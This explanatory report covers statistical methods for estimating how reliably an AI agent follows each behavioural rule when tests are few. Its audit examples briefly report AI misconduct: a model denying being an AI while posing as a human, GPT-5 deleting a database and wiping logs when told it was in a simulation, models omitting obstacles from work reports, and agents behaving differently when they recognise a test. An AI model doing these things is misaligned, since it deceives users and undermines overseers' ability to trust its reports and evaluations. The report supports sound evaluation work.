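# Estimating an AI agent's compliance with each behavioural rule from sparse test data

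## What a per-rule compliance score estimates

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on its own by reading messages, looking things up, calling other software and acting on what it finds. Companies that build or deploy agents write down how they want them to behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Each document breaks down into about two hundred separate requirements. A per-rule compliance score is an estimate, based on tests, of how reliably an agent follows one of them. That reliability is easy to estimate from hundreds of tests, but for many requirements evaluators have only a handful or none.

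Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent under six rules, and its testers have collected this record. (The agent is invented, and the percentages are own arithmetic.)

| Rule | Passes | Tests | Passes divided by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before giving account data | 188 | 200 | 94% |
| Keep the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the agent) confidential | 57 | 60 | 95% |
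| Ask for approval before an irreversible action | 19 | 20 (latest failed) | 95% |
| Never deny being an AI | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Report its own mistakes | 2 | 3 (latest failed) | 67% |
| Pass threats of self-harm to a human | 0 | 0 | none |

The agent passed 2 of 3 tests of whether it reports its mistakes. Its 67% looks bad beside the 94% at the top, but a single different verdict would have made it 100% or 33%, so we can conclude little from it. The testers have no data on how the agent handles threats of self-harm, where a failure could lead to a death. The company still has to decide whether to put the agent in front of customers.

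### The rate and the score

A *rule* is one behavioural requirement that an evaluator can test separately. A *test* is one run of the agent in a situation where the rule applies. Its *verdict* is 1 if the agent complied and 0 if it violated the rule. The *judge* that gives the verdict can be a short program, such as one that checks whether the agent issued a refund before anyone approved it, a person who reads the conversation, or another language model. The *raw rate*, in the last column of the table, is passes divided by tests.

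The *compliance rate* is the probability that the agent complies with a rule in a situation drawn from a stated mix of situations. The same requirement can have very different rates in different circumstances, so a rate quoted without its mix is incomplete. For example, *GPT 5.5*, a review by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) of the safety document that OpenAI released with its model GPT-5.5, gives the model's rate of asking for confirmation as 94% in general and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages.

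Evaluators can't observe the compliance rate directly, so they estimate it by computing a *score* from the verdicts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, makes much the same distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ beyond it is weak. In the example, the testers know for certain that the agent passed 188 of the 200 identity checks, but they have to estimate how often it will comply in the other situations customers bring.

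An agent's score on a single run can differ widely from its underlying pass rate. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes an agent that passed 17 of 27 web-search questions in a single run, or 63%. An estimate that accounted for repeated runs centred on 54%, and the most probable number of questions that the agent would pass more than nine times in ten was only 6. So a good share of the 17 passes came from questions that the agent gets right on some runs and wrong on others.

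### How much luck there is in a run of passes

The simplest model of testing treats each test as a pass/fail trial. The chance of a pass is the same every time and doesn't depend on the other results. The *binomial distribution* then gives the probability of each possible number of passes.

An agent that complies 95% of the time passes twenty tests in a row with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a perfect record over twenty tests is an ordinary result for an agent that breaks the rule once in twenty. The same agent gets exactly 19 passes about 38% of the time, and an agent that complies 90% of the time does so about 27% of the time. The example agent's 19 in 20 on asking for approval therefore fits either rate quite well. Two passes in three tests narrow down the rate even less. An agent with a 95% rate gets that result about 14% of the time, and one with a 30% rate gets it about 19%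 of the time. The probabilities are this report's own calculations.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of how framing and social signals affect compliance, already uses this statistical model, treating every proportion as a binomial rate over independent trials. Each experimental condition had 25 trials, which the study calls too few to interpret alone, and it bases its claims about each AI model on that model's results across all conditions. For GPT-OSS, 4,290 trials gave a compliance rate of 88.6%, with an uncertainty range about two percentage points wide. A company with only three tests of a rule lacks the additional trials needed for an estimate this precise.

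The assumption that runs are independent can fail. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) mentions a result from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, where an agent's performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight of eight runs. If every task had carried the same 60% chance and the runs had been independent, the agent would have succeeded all eight times less than 2% of the time (own arithmetic). Probably some tasks were reliably easy for the agent and others reliably hard. Twenty runs of one situation therefore provide less information about a mix of situations than one run each of twenty different situations.

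### Prior, posterior and two kinds of interval

The *prior* is a probability distribution that describes how plausible an evaluator finds each compliance rate before seeing any verdicts. A flat prior gives equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100%, while someone who has tested dozens of similar agents might put most of the weight above 90%. As a crude example, an evaluator might think that only two rates are possible for the rule on reporting mistakes, 95% and 50%, and that both are equally likely.

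The *posterior* is the distribution after the verdicts have come in. To get it, the evaluator multiplies the prior weight of each rate by the probability of the observed verdicts at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Two passes in three tests have a probability of about 14% at the higher rate and 38% at the lower one, so the equal weights shift to 27% for the higher and 73% for the lower. If the evaluator had started out 90% confident in the higher rate, the same tests would have lowered that confidence to 76% (own arithmetic). With so few tests, the prior still determines which rate comes out as more probable. With no tests, the posterior is the same as the prior, and any claim about how the agent handles threats of self-harm has to rest on assumptions or on evidence from elsewhere. In practice, evaluators spread the prior over all possible rates, most often with a Beta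 distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of passes and violations.

A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples. If testers repeated a whole round of tests many times on an unchanged agent and computed a 95% confidence interval after each round, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% describes the procedure, since any single interval either contains the true rate or misses it, and the testers cannot tell which.

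A *credible interval* is a range that holds the true rate with a stated posterior probability. Most people want such a range, and many wrongly think a confidence interval provides it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call this confusion common. A credible interval depends on the prior, but they evaluate both kinds of interval the same way, by simulating tests with a known true rate and counting how often the interval contains it. Neither kind, in its basic form, allows for a judge that gives wrong verdicts or for test situations that differ from the ones customers bring.

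### Why one average does not answer the question

Combining results across rules does not make up for having few tests of a particular rule. The example agent passes 278 of its 295 tests, or 94.2%, but 200 of the 295 concern identity checks. If the agent had failed all three tests on reporting its mistakes, the total would have fallen only to 93.6%. The rule on self-harm has no tests, so it does not affect the total. Averaging the five raw rates instead yields 90%, but it gives the three verdicts on reporting mistakes the same weight as the 200 on identity checks, and it still leaves out the untested rule (own arithmetic).

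Guo and Wolfe (2026) give a similar caution about OpenAI's own figures in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, which presents a suite of tests for the Model Spec. Overall compliance on these tests ranges from 72% for the older model GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, since the scores are "not weighted by importance or distribution in real-world use cases", and to compare models section by section. The average can help to show which of two models follows the document better when both take the same tests, but a company cannot use it to determine whether its agent will admit a mistake. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, wants developers to report an evaluation for each behaviour in their specifications or explain why they have none.

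### Why the data are thin

Specifications contain so many rules that even a large test set may include few tests of any one rule. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's document into 205 testable requirements and OpenAI's into 197. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides OpenAI's more coarsely, into 46 statements with 20 test prompts each. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec, an average of 2.6 per clause (own arithmetic), so the typical clause is about as well tested as the example agent's reporting of mistakes. They call the result a "low-resolution view" and plan denser coverage. Bowyer and colleagues observe the same problem in tests of ability. FrontierMath, a collection of about 300 hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

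Agent runs also cost money, because an agent may take dozens of steps in one test and every step uses a paid model. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a shared system for testing agents on tasks that include customer service, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, or under two dollars a run. At that rate, a hundred tests for each of two hundred rules would cost roughly $37,000 for a single version of a single agent (own arithmetic). Other tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through a set of programming tasks at several hundred dollars, and one pass through a longer-running set at over $2,200 for the most expensive model. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers have cut the computing needed for question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order, but the savings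 for agents have reached only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

An agent's ordinary logs contain few examples of rare situations. A customer-service agent checks identities all day but may meet a threat of self-harm only once in many thousands of conversations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) refers to "a long tail of contexts and edge cases that only show up at scale". Testers can stage rare situations, but only those they think of, and Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that their prompts so far cover simple, everyday scenarios and leave out adversarial ones. Violations can also go unnoticed, as in Chan's example of a user who does not realise that a model has manipulated them.

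When a company replaces the model behind its agent, the old verdicts describe a system that no longer answers customers. They are still somewhat useful because successive versions often behave alike, but there are important exceptions. OpenAI's document on its GPT-6.2 models, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to the previous model's on most alignment evaluations, but the new models were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An evaluator who had carried all the old verdicts forward would have been roughly right on most rules and too optimistic about a rule similar to "report its own mistakes". An evaluator can give older verdicts less weight, as an exponentially weighted average does, but this leaves even less data for the rules that had little to begin with.

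The rules also change. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and again on 29 October, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. The October revision reorganised the document around five values, and OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi notes that the requirement to control side effects moved from the level that users cannot override to one that they can override explicitly. He also cites a Claude model's opinion that the move makes no functional difference. Even so, an evaluator would have to check whether old verdicts on side effects still apply before combining them with new ones.

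### What people use the score for

A company about to release an agent needs to know how likely it is that the compliance rate is above some minimum, which will differ between rules. If the agent passes all twelve tests of the rule that it never deny being an AI, that might be enough evidence for a company that wants 80% compliance, but it cannot be enough for one that wants 99%, because an agent with a 90% compliance rate would pass all twelve about 28% of the time (own arithmetic). Chan warns that even the difference between scores of 95% and 98% may not be meaningful.

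*Restriction.* A company can also release the agent with restrictions, such as sending every irreversible action to a member of staff. To inform that decision, the score has to measure compliance in the situations the restriction would cover. If a violation does far more damage than an unnecessary referral, the low end of the score's plausible range is a better guide than the best estimate.

*Repair.* To fix a fault, developers need to know which rule the agent breaks and under what circumstances. A single transcript of the agent hiding a mistake may help them more than any percentage. They also need scores that respond to change. OpenAI adjusted how its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after comparing versions and seeing that their resistance to manipulation by users had worsened. After a repair, a score that still relies on earlier failures will understate the agent's compliance.

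*Further testing.* Someone with a budget for fifty more tests cares less about the estimates than about how uncertain they are and how much harm a violation would do. More identity checks can wait, since there are already 200. The first new tests should probably go to threats of self-harm, the only rule in the table with no raw rate.

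## Deciding what counts as one test of a rule

Before testers run any new tests, they have to decide what counts as one test. The example agent passed 19 of 20 tests of asking for approval, but that count depends on how testers defined the rule, which conversations they judged it to apply to, what they did with runs that ended early, and whether they counted five runs of one scenario as five tests or one. With other choices, the same transcripts could have produced 14 passes in 15 tests, or 20 verdicts with about as much information as 7 independent ones.

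### Splitting a specification into rules

Specifications are written in prose, and evaluators disagree about how finely to divide them, as the counts of 46 and 197 for OpenAI's Model Spec show. A coarse split gives each rule more tests but mixes behaviours that may have different rates. Suppose the example agent's 20 approval tests were 12 refunds and 8 account deletions, and the one failure was a deletion. If approval is one rule, the agent scores 95%. If refunds and deletions are separate rules, it scores 12 in 12 on refunds and 7 in 8, or 87.5%, on deletions (own arithmetic). The company may well want two scores, because a deleted account is harder to restore than a refund, but each score is then based on fewer tests. When in doubt, testers should record the finer split, because they can combine verdicts later but can't separate them if they kept only the total.

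A single statement can also contain demands that conflict. One of the Model Spec statements in SpecEval tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if it were wrong, and to offer a disclaimer and generic precautions instead. Most models scored badly on it. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had failed responses for explaining how to perform CPR, which the person in danger needed. They blame the statement's wording. Splitting it into two rules, one about acting on danger and one about the limits of advice, would at least have shown which demand the models were failing, though an evaluator would still have to decide which rule takes priority when they conflict.

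### When a rule applies

A test should count towards an agent's compliance rate only if the rule applied in it. For example, Anthropic's constitution limits the rule "never deny being an AI" to users who sincerely want to know. If a user has asked the agent to play a human character and then asks, in character, whether it is an AI, a denial doesn't violate the rule and an admission isn't much evidence of compliance. Including such conversations can raise or lower the score without telling testers anything about the agent.

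Cases where the company itself has told the agent to pose as a human are harder to decide. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports that failures persist in this area, among others. In one of the audit's conversations, Claude Opus 4.6, playing an employee called Megan Rivera, denied being an AI five times and admitted it only when the customer threatened to close her account. Such denials made up four of the model's seven confirmed violations. The constitution also tells Claude to lean towards following a company's instructions, so an evaluator could argue that the instruction to pose as a human suspended the rule. The auditors counted the denials as violations, and the word "never" supports that reading. For a company that gives its agent a human name and a life story, the example agent's 12 in 12 means little unless some of the twelve tests included such an instruction.

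In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their own rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then checked whether they followed them. An *absolute* rule has no exceptions, a *conditional* rule allows the model to comply with a request when a stated condition holds, and an *adaptive* rule also depends on framing, such as a fictional setting. Mittal left a prompt out of the denominator if the stated rule didn't settle how the model should respond to it. If the rule was too vague to test, Mittal left out the whole category and reported the number of such categories separately.

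Without that separate number, readers could overestimate how much of a model's behaviour its score covers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.80 on the categories for which it stated a testable rule, far above GPT-4.1's 0.545, but it stated no testable rule for 13 of the 45 categories. Counting those 13 as zero would cut its score to 0.57 (own arithmetic), barely above GPT-4.1's. Zero is probably too harsh, since a model can't break a rule it never stated.

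### Runs that end without an answer

Exclusions are safest when they depend on the situation and testers fix them before the run, and risky when they depend on what the agent did. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested a purchasing agent that had to recommend a supplier, and excluded every run in which it named none. Those runs made up between 0.2% and 12.7% of the total, depending on the model, and left 15 to 25 usable runs in each condition. The researchers therefore treat their compliance rates as upper bounds. If an agent named a supplier in only 15 of 25 runs and always chose a permitted one, its rate would be 100% with the exclusion and 60% if every other run counted as a failure (own arithmetic). Neither figure is quite right, because an agent that replies with a question hasn't broken the rule but also hasn't shown what it would do next.

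The example agent could have the same problem. Suppose that in 5 of its 19 passes on asking for approval, it gave up on the task before reaching the irreversible action. Without those runs its record is 14 in 15, or 93% (own arithmetic). The rate hardly changes, but it rests on a quarter less evidence. If abandoned tasks count as passes, a more capable successor could also score lower while being no less willing to ask, because it would reach the irreversible action more often. I would publish the number of unfinished runs next to the score, whichever way the testers count them.

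### How the choice of situations shapes the percentage

SpecEval shows how much a compliance percentage can depend on how testers choose prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts for each statement, answered them, and graded its own answers from 1 to 5. Ahmed and colleagues then kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly over the grades, to get both compliant and non-compliant responses. This gave 2,360 prompts, covering the 46 OpenAI statements, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a Google dialogue system.

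An even spread puts about four of the 20 prompts at each grade. Suppose GPT-4.1 would earn one of the top two grades 95% of the time in ordinary use. On the selected prompts, it would earn them in only 8 cases out of 20, or 40% (own arithmetic). SpecEval's published scores come from a separate yes-or-no judgement, so they needn't be 40%, but they are distorted in the same way. The selection may also be unfair to GPT-4.1, because it favours prompts on which that model did badly. This method is good for finding weak spots but gives a poor estimate of how often a model complies in ordinary use.

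Ahmed and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2026, but it covers older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced several times. When each company's model judged itself, Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports a 2026 audit that deliberately put models under pressure. The auditor, a language model running a tool called Petri, played the user and simulated the software around the agent for up to 30 turns per conversation. The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort.

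For most models, each requirement got about one conversation. Sonnet 4.6 had 4 confirmed violations in 205 conversations covering 205 requirements, and GPT-5.2 had 7 in 197 covering 197. The auditors didn't repeat the conversations because of the cost. The percentages are therefore averages over a whole document under adversarial pressure. They are good evidence that Sonnet 4.6 resists that pressure much better than Sonnet 4 did, but each rule has only one verdict, and a model that broke a rule half the time would have had an even chance of passing. The results for the two documents are also hard to compare, because the auditors used a cheaper model to run the OpenAI conversations.

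The same team also ran an automated search across 55 high-priority requirements for prompts that reliably trigger violations. It found 106 confirmed violations by Sonnet 4.6, which had 4 in the conversations. Developers can use these results to find faults to repair, but not to calculate a compliance rate. The count has no useful denominator, because the search focuses on prompts that trigger violations and would probably have found more if it had run longer.

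### Stating the mix of situations

Even without an adversary, the rate for one rule can swing widely. The purchasing agent in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* worked in a simulated company chat and had to buy a toner cartridge. A regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and the suppliers with the environmental certificate it favoured cost nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers varied how firmly the agent's instructions stated the regulation and what they told it about fines. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in these percentages of runs:

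| Wording of the regulation | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified suppliers required | 100% | 34% | 86% | 100% |
| Regulation mentioned neutrally | 40% | 10% | 66% | 86% |
| Any supplier explicitly allowed | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

With the firm wording, Gemini's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the instructions mentioned an unlikely audit and a fine of $2,400. The fine equalled the price difference between the cheapest certified and uncertified suppliers, so an occasional fine cost less than obeying. The researchers suggest that a small penalty leads a model to treat a prohibition as a price. Gemini was the extreme case, and nine of the twelve models stayed at 84% or above in the same condition.

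Gemini's compliance rate depends on which cells are included. The plain average of all twelve is 46.5%. In the bottom row, the instructions said that the agent could use any supplier, so it is doubtful that there was a rule to break. Without that row the average is 65%, and the top row alone averages 80% (own arithmetic). Each average would match the rate in a real purchasing department only if that department met the included conditions equally often.

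deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes making the shares part of the claim. A company would declare how often it expects each kind of situation, and the failure rate would be the average over that mix:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of situation *c*) × (failure rate in situation *c*)

The claim would also specify the agent's exact configuration, a maximum failure rate, a confidence level and the number of tasks after which the claim expires. It would expire early if the configuration changed or monitoring raised an alarm. For the example agent, it might read: "In a mix of 80% refunds and 20% account deletions, this version acts without approval in fewer than 22% of cases, with 95% confidence, for the next 50,000 conversations." Nineteen passes in 20 tests would barely support that (own arithmetic), if the tests were independent and came from the declared mix.

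The share of each situation can affect the overall rate as much as the agent's behaviour does. Suppose an agent asks for approval 99% of the time in ordinary conversations and 60% of the time when the customer is in a hurry. Its overall rate is 97% if 5% of customers are in a hurry, but 87% if 30% are (own arithmetic). This is a realistic concern, because in the purchasing experiments a deadline reduced compliance to 9% or below in all twelve models when the regulation had neutral wording and a small fine.

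A company that wants a good score has a reason to declare an easy mix. deVadoss would impose a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the company's later traffic, and proves that this limits the understatement but doesn't eliminate it. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations and involves no real AI system. A company launching its first agent also has no traffic on which to base a mix. It can still report the rate for each kind of situation separately, so that anyone with better information about the shares can recalculate the average.

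Drawing tests in proportion to the mix is wasteful for rare situations. If threats of self-harm made up 1% of conversations, testers would need about 2,000 tests to get 20 of them. It takes fewer tests to stage those 20 directly and weight their results at 1% afterwards.

### Ten runs of one prompt

Testers often run a prompt several times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that responses to one prompt share its difficulty and topic. Repeats therefore tell testers less about compliance with the rule than new prompts would.

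A simple formula puts a number on this. Let *p* be the compliance rate, so that the variance of a single verdict is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent verdicts has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Now suppose testers run each prompt *m* times, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. At ρ = 0, such runs are no more alike than runs of different prompts. At ρ = 1, every prompt either always passes or always fails. Each verdict now shares its prompt with *m* − 1 others, and each of those adds a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, so the effective sample size is

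*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the factor the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to Kish.

If the example agent's 20 approval tests were 4 prompts run 5 times each, with ρ = 0.5, the factor would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the tests would count as 20/3, or about 7, independent tests. Ten runs of a single prompt would count as 1.8. Running each of the 4 prompts 50 times would give 200 runs but an effective number of only 7.8, and further repetition could not raise it above 8 (own arithmetic). Twenty different prompts, run once each, would count as the full 20 if they were independent.

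The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the available measurements are lower. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.171, so its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, found 0.258 with 20 runs per prompt, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407. At those correlations, the 4 prompts run 5 times would be equivalent to 10 to 12 independent tests (own arithmetic). But the Gemini responses came from eight model variants, and repeated runs of a single agent are probably more alike. Neither study measured rule-following by agents, so testers should estimate ρ from their own data where they have enough.

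*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate from the data how similar the verdicts within each group are. According to *GYROval*, this method usually needs at least about 50 groups and tends to understate the uncertainty with fewer. A rule with few tests usually won't have that many. With 4 prompts, the practical choice is to try the formula with a few plausible values of ρ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this a first-order heuristic and prefers a model that includes the correlation directly. It also warns that prompts from the same template or paraphrase family are correlated, so twenty rewordings of one refund request are not twenty independent tests.

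Testers also have to use the same unit in the numerator and the denominator. The same work discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Dividing the four prompts by 1,640 responses would give 0.2% (own arithmetic), which is neither a rate per prompt nor a rate per response.

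Some evaluators merge repeated runs into one verdict, which avoids the false precision but can change what the score measures. Mittal ran each prompt three times and took the majority. The constitution auditors used Petri to try several branches of a conversation, and counted a violation when Opus 4.6 denied being Claude in one branch and admitted it in others. An agent that complies in 80% of independent attempts would score 90% by majority of three, but 51% if any failure in the three runs counted as a violation (own arithmetic). Averaging each prompt's runs, then averaging across prompts, keeps the score at 80%. Asking a judge to grade the same run again adds no tests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by a model gave only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

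### When the agent recognises a test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers, but it may not if it can tell the two apart. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could distinguish real from simulated situations with 80% accuracy, up from 62% for Sonnet 4.5. This makes the improvement measured in the constitution audit harder to interpret. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* acknowledges that outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from training on the constitutions, how much from better training in general and how much from models noticing that they are being tested.

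deVadoss gives a simple model of the bias. If an agent fails at rate *p* in real use, recognises a share *d* of the tests, and cuts its failures by a fraction ε when it does, then testers will measure a failure rate of *p*(1 − *d*ε). Take an agent that fails 20% of the time with customers, recognises 80% of tests and halves its failures in those. It will show a failure rate of 12%, so testers will report 88% compliance where customers get 80% (own arithmetic). More tests of the same kind won't help, because they only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong number.

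The bias can also lower a score, because an agent that takes its actions to be harmless may behave worse in a test than it would at work. In one of the audit's conversations, the user told GPT-5 that everything around it was a simulation. The model deleted a customer database, sent dismissal emails to 523 employees and wiped the system logs, all in the simulated environment. Testers therefore can't allow for recognition by subtracting a few points from every score.

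One remedy is to make tests look more like work. The purchasing experiments used an informal company chat for this reason, which probably helps, but some models may still have noticed the test. deVadoss suggests auditing real traffic. An auditor picks conversations at random, commits to the selection in encrypted form before they take place, and judges them afterwards. The agent can't behave better in the audited conversations because nothing distinguishes them from the rest. This requires an independent judge and a way to establish afterwards whether the agent complied. Auditing would suit identity checks better than threats of self-harm, which come up too rarely. It would also detect a failure to pass on a threat only after the failure had affected a real person, so testers still have to stage those conversations as realistically as they can.

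## Estimating one rule's rate from its own tests

Once testers have settled what counts as a test, they can count each rule's passes and violations. The simplest estimate of the compliance rate is the raw rate, which is the number of passes divided by the number of tests. If the tests are independent and come from the stated mix of situations, the raw rate is right on average, meaning that overestimates and underestimates would cancel out over many rounds of testing. But it doesn't show how many tests it is based on. The example agent has a raw rate of 95% both on asking for approval, from 20 tests, and on keeping the system prompt confidential, from 60. A range around each rate should show that difference.

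### The textbook interval and how it fails

Most introductory courses teach the *normal interval*. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent verdicts varies roughly along a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. With *n* tests and a raw rate *p̂*, the 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

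For the 188 passes in 200 identity checks, this gives a sensible range of 90.7% to 97.3%. For 19 passes in 20 on asking for approval, it gives 85.4% to 104.6%, although compliance can't exceed 100%. For 12 in 12 on never denying being an AI, the term under the square root is zero, so the range is 100% to 100%, which would mean we could be certain after twelve conversations that the agent will never break the rule. For 2 in 3 on reporting mistakes, the range is 13% to 120% (own arithmetic).

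These failures are common when an agent mostly complies. Bowyer and colleagues give the condition under which the interval extends outside the possible range. Under that condition, the upper end exceeds 100% whenever 14 or more tests include one, two or three violations (own arithmetic). With no violations, the interval has zero width. So with 14 or more tests, the formula gives a usable range only if the agent breaks the rule at least four times.

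Cutting the range off at 100% would hide the problem without fixing it. The formula estimates the spread of the results from the raw rate, so a raw rate close to 100% gives an estimated spread close to zero. When an agent happens to do well in a small number of tests, the formula both overestimates its compliance and understates the uncertainty.

### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The *Wilson interval* avoids this by working out the spread separately for each possible true rate. It contains every rate *p* for which the observed result would have been unsurprising, meaning that *p̂* lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*:

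|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ± *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For 19 compliant results in 20 tests, the Wilson interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. To check the lower end, suppose the true rate were 76.4%. The standard error over 20 tests would be 9.5 points, and adding 1.96 times that, or 18.6 points, gives the observed 95%. For 57 in 60, also a raw rate of 95%, the interval is 86.3% to 98.3%, so the 40 additional tests raise the lower end by about ten points. For 12 in 12, the interval runs from 76% to 100% (own arithmetic), which is a much more reasonable conclusion from twelve conversations than certainty that the agent always complies.

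The Wilson interval is centred on the pass rate the agent would have if its record included about 3.84 more tests, half of them passes. This moves the centre from the raw rate of 95% down to 87.7% for 19 passes in 20 tests, but only from 94% to 93.2% for 188 in 200 (own arithmetic).

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell-curve approximation used by both methods so far. For 19 passes in 20 tests, it runs from 75.1% to 99.9%. The lower end is the rate at which 19 or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which 19 or fewer would. For 12 passes in 12, the lower end is 73.5%, because an agent with that rate would pass twelve tests in a row 2.5% of the time (own arithmetic). The method guarantees that, whatever the true rate, at least 95% of such intervals will contain it. However, the interval is usually wider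 than it needs to be, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson.

The rule on threats of self-harm has no tests, so neither method can narrow down its compliance rate. Wilson's formula requires a raw rate, which is undefined here, and Clopper–Pearson gives the whole range from 0% to 100%.

### From a prior to a posterior

The Bayesian approach starts with a prior and can therefore describe every rule, including the untested one. A Beta prior, written Beta(*a*, *b*), gives each rate *p* a weight proportional to

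*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

Suppose the agent then passes *s* tests and violates the rule in *f*. If its true rate is *p*, the probability of that sequence of verdicts is *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*, because each pass contributes a factor *p* and each violation a factor 1 − *p*. Multiplying the prior weight by this probability gives

*p*^(*a* + *s* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* + *f* − 1)

This is the same formula with larger exponents, so the posterior is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). To update the distribution, an evaluator adds the passes to the first parameter and the violations to the second. The mean of the posterior is

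(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the raw rate. The prior counts as *a* + *b* tests and the record as *s* + *f*.

The flat prior described earlier is Beta(1, 1), also called the *uniform prior*, and it counts as two tests, one passed and one failed. For 2 passes in 3 tests, the posterior is Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 3/5, or 60%. The prior supplies two fifths of the weight in that estimate, but only 1% in the estimate for the 200 identity checks. The order of the verdicts doesn't affect the calculation, so the failures in the latest tests on approval and on reporting mistakes count the same as earlier failures would.

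These are the results for all six rules, with 95% intervals (own arithmetic). Each credible interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end.

| Rule | Record | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Posterior mean | Credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 188 in 200 | 90.7–97.3% | 89.8–96.5% | 93.6% | 89.8–96.5% |
| Keep system prompt confidential | 57 in 60 | 89.5–100.5% | 86.3–98.3% | 93.5% | 86.3–98.2% |
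| Ask for approval | 19 in 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% | 90.9% | 76.2–98.8% |
| Never deny being an AI | 12 in 12 | 100–100% | 75.7–100% | 92.9% | 75.3–99.8% |
| Report its own mistakes | 2 in 3 | 13–120% | 21–94% | 60% | 19–93% |
| Pass on threats of self-harm | no tests | none | none | 50% | 2.5–97.5% |

The last row describes only the prior, which has a mean of 50% and a central 95% interval from 2.5% to 97.5%. Publishing the 50% without the interval or the number of tests makes an untested rule look like one the agent breaks half the time.

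For tested rules, the Wilson and credible intervals are nearly the same, though they have different interpretations. A company that dislikes priors can use Wilson intervals for these rules and lose very little.

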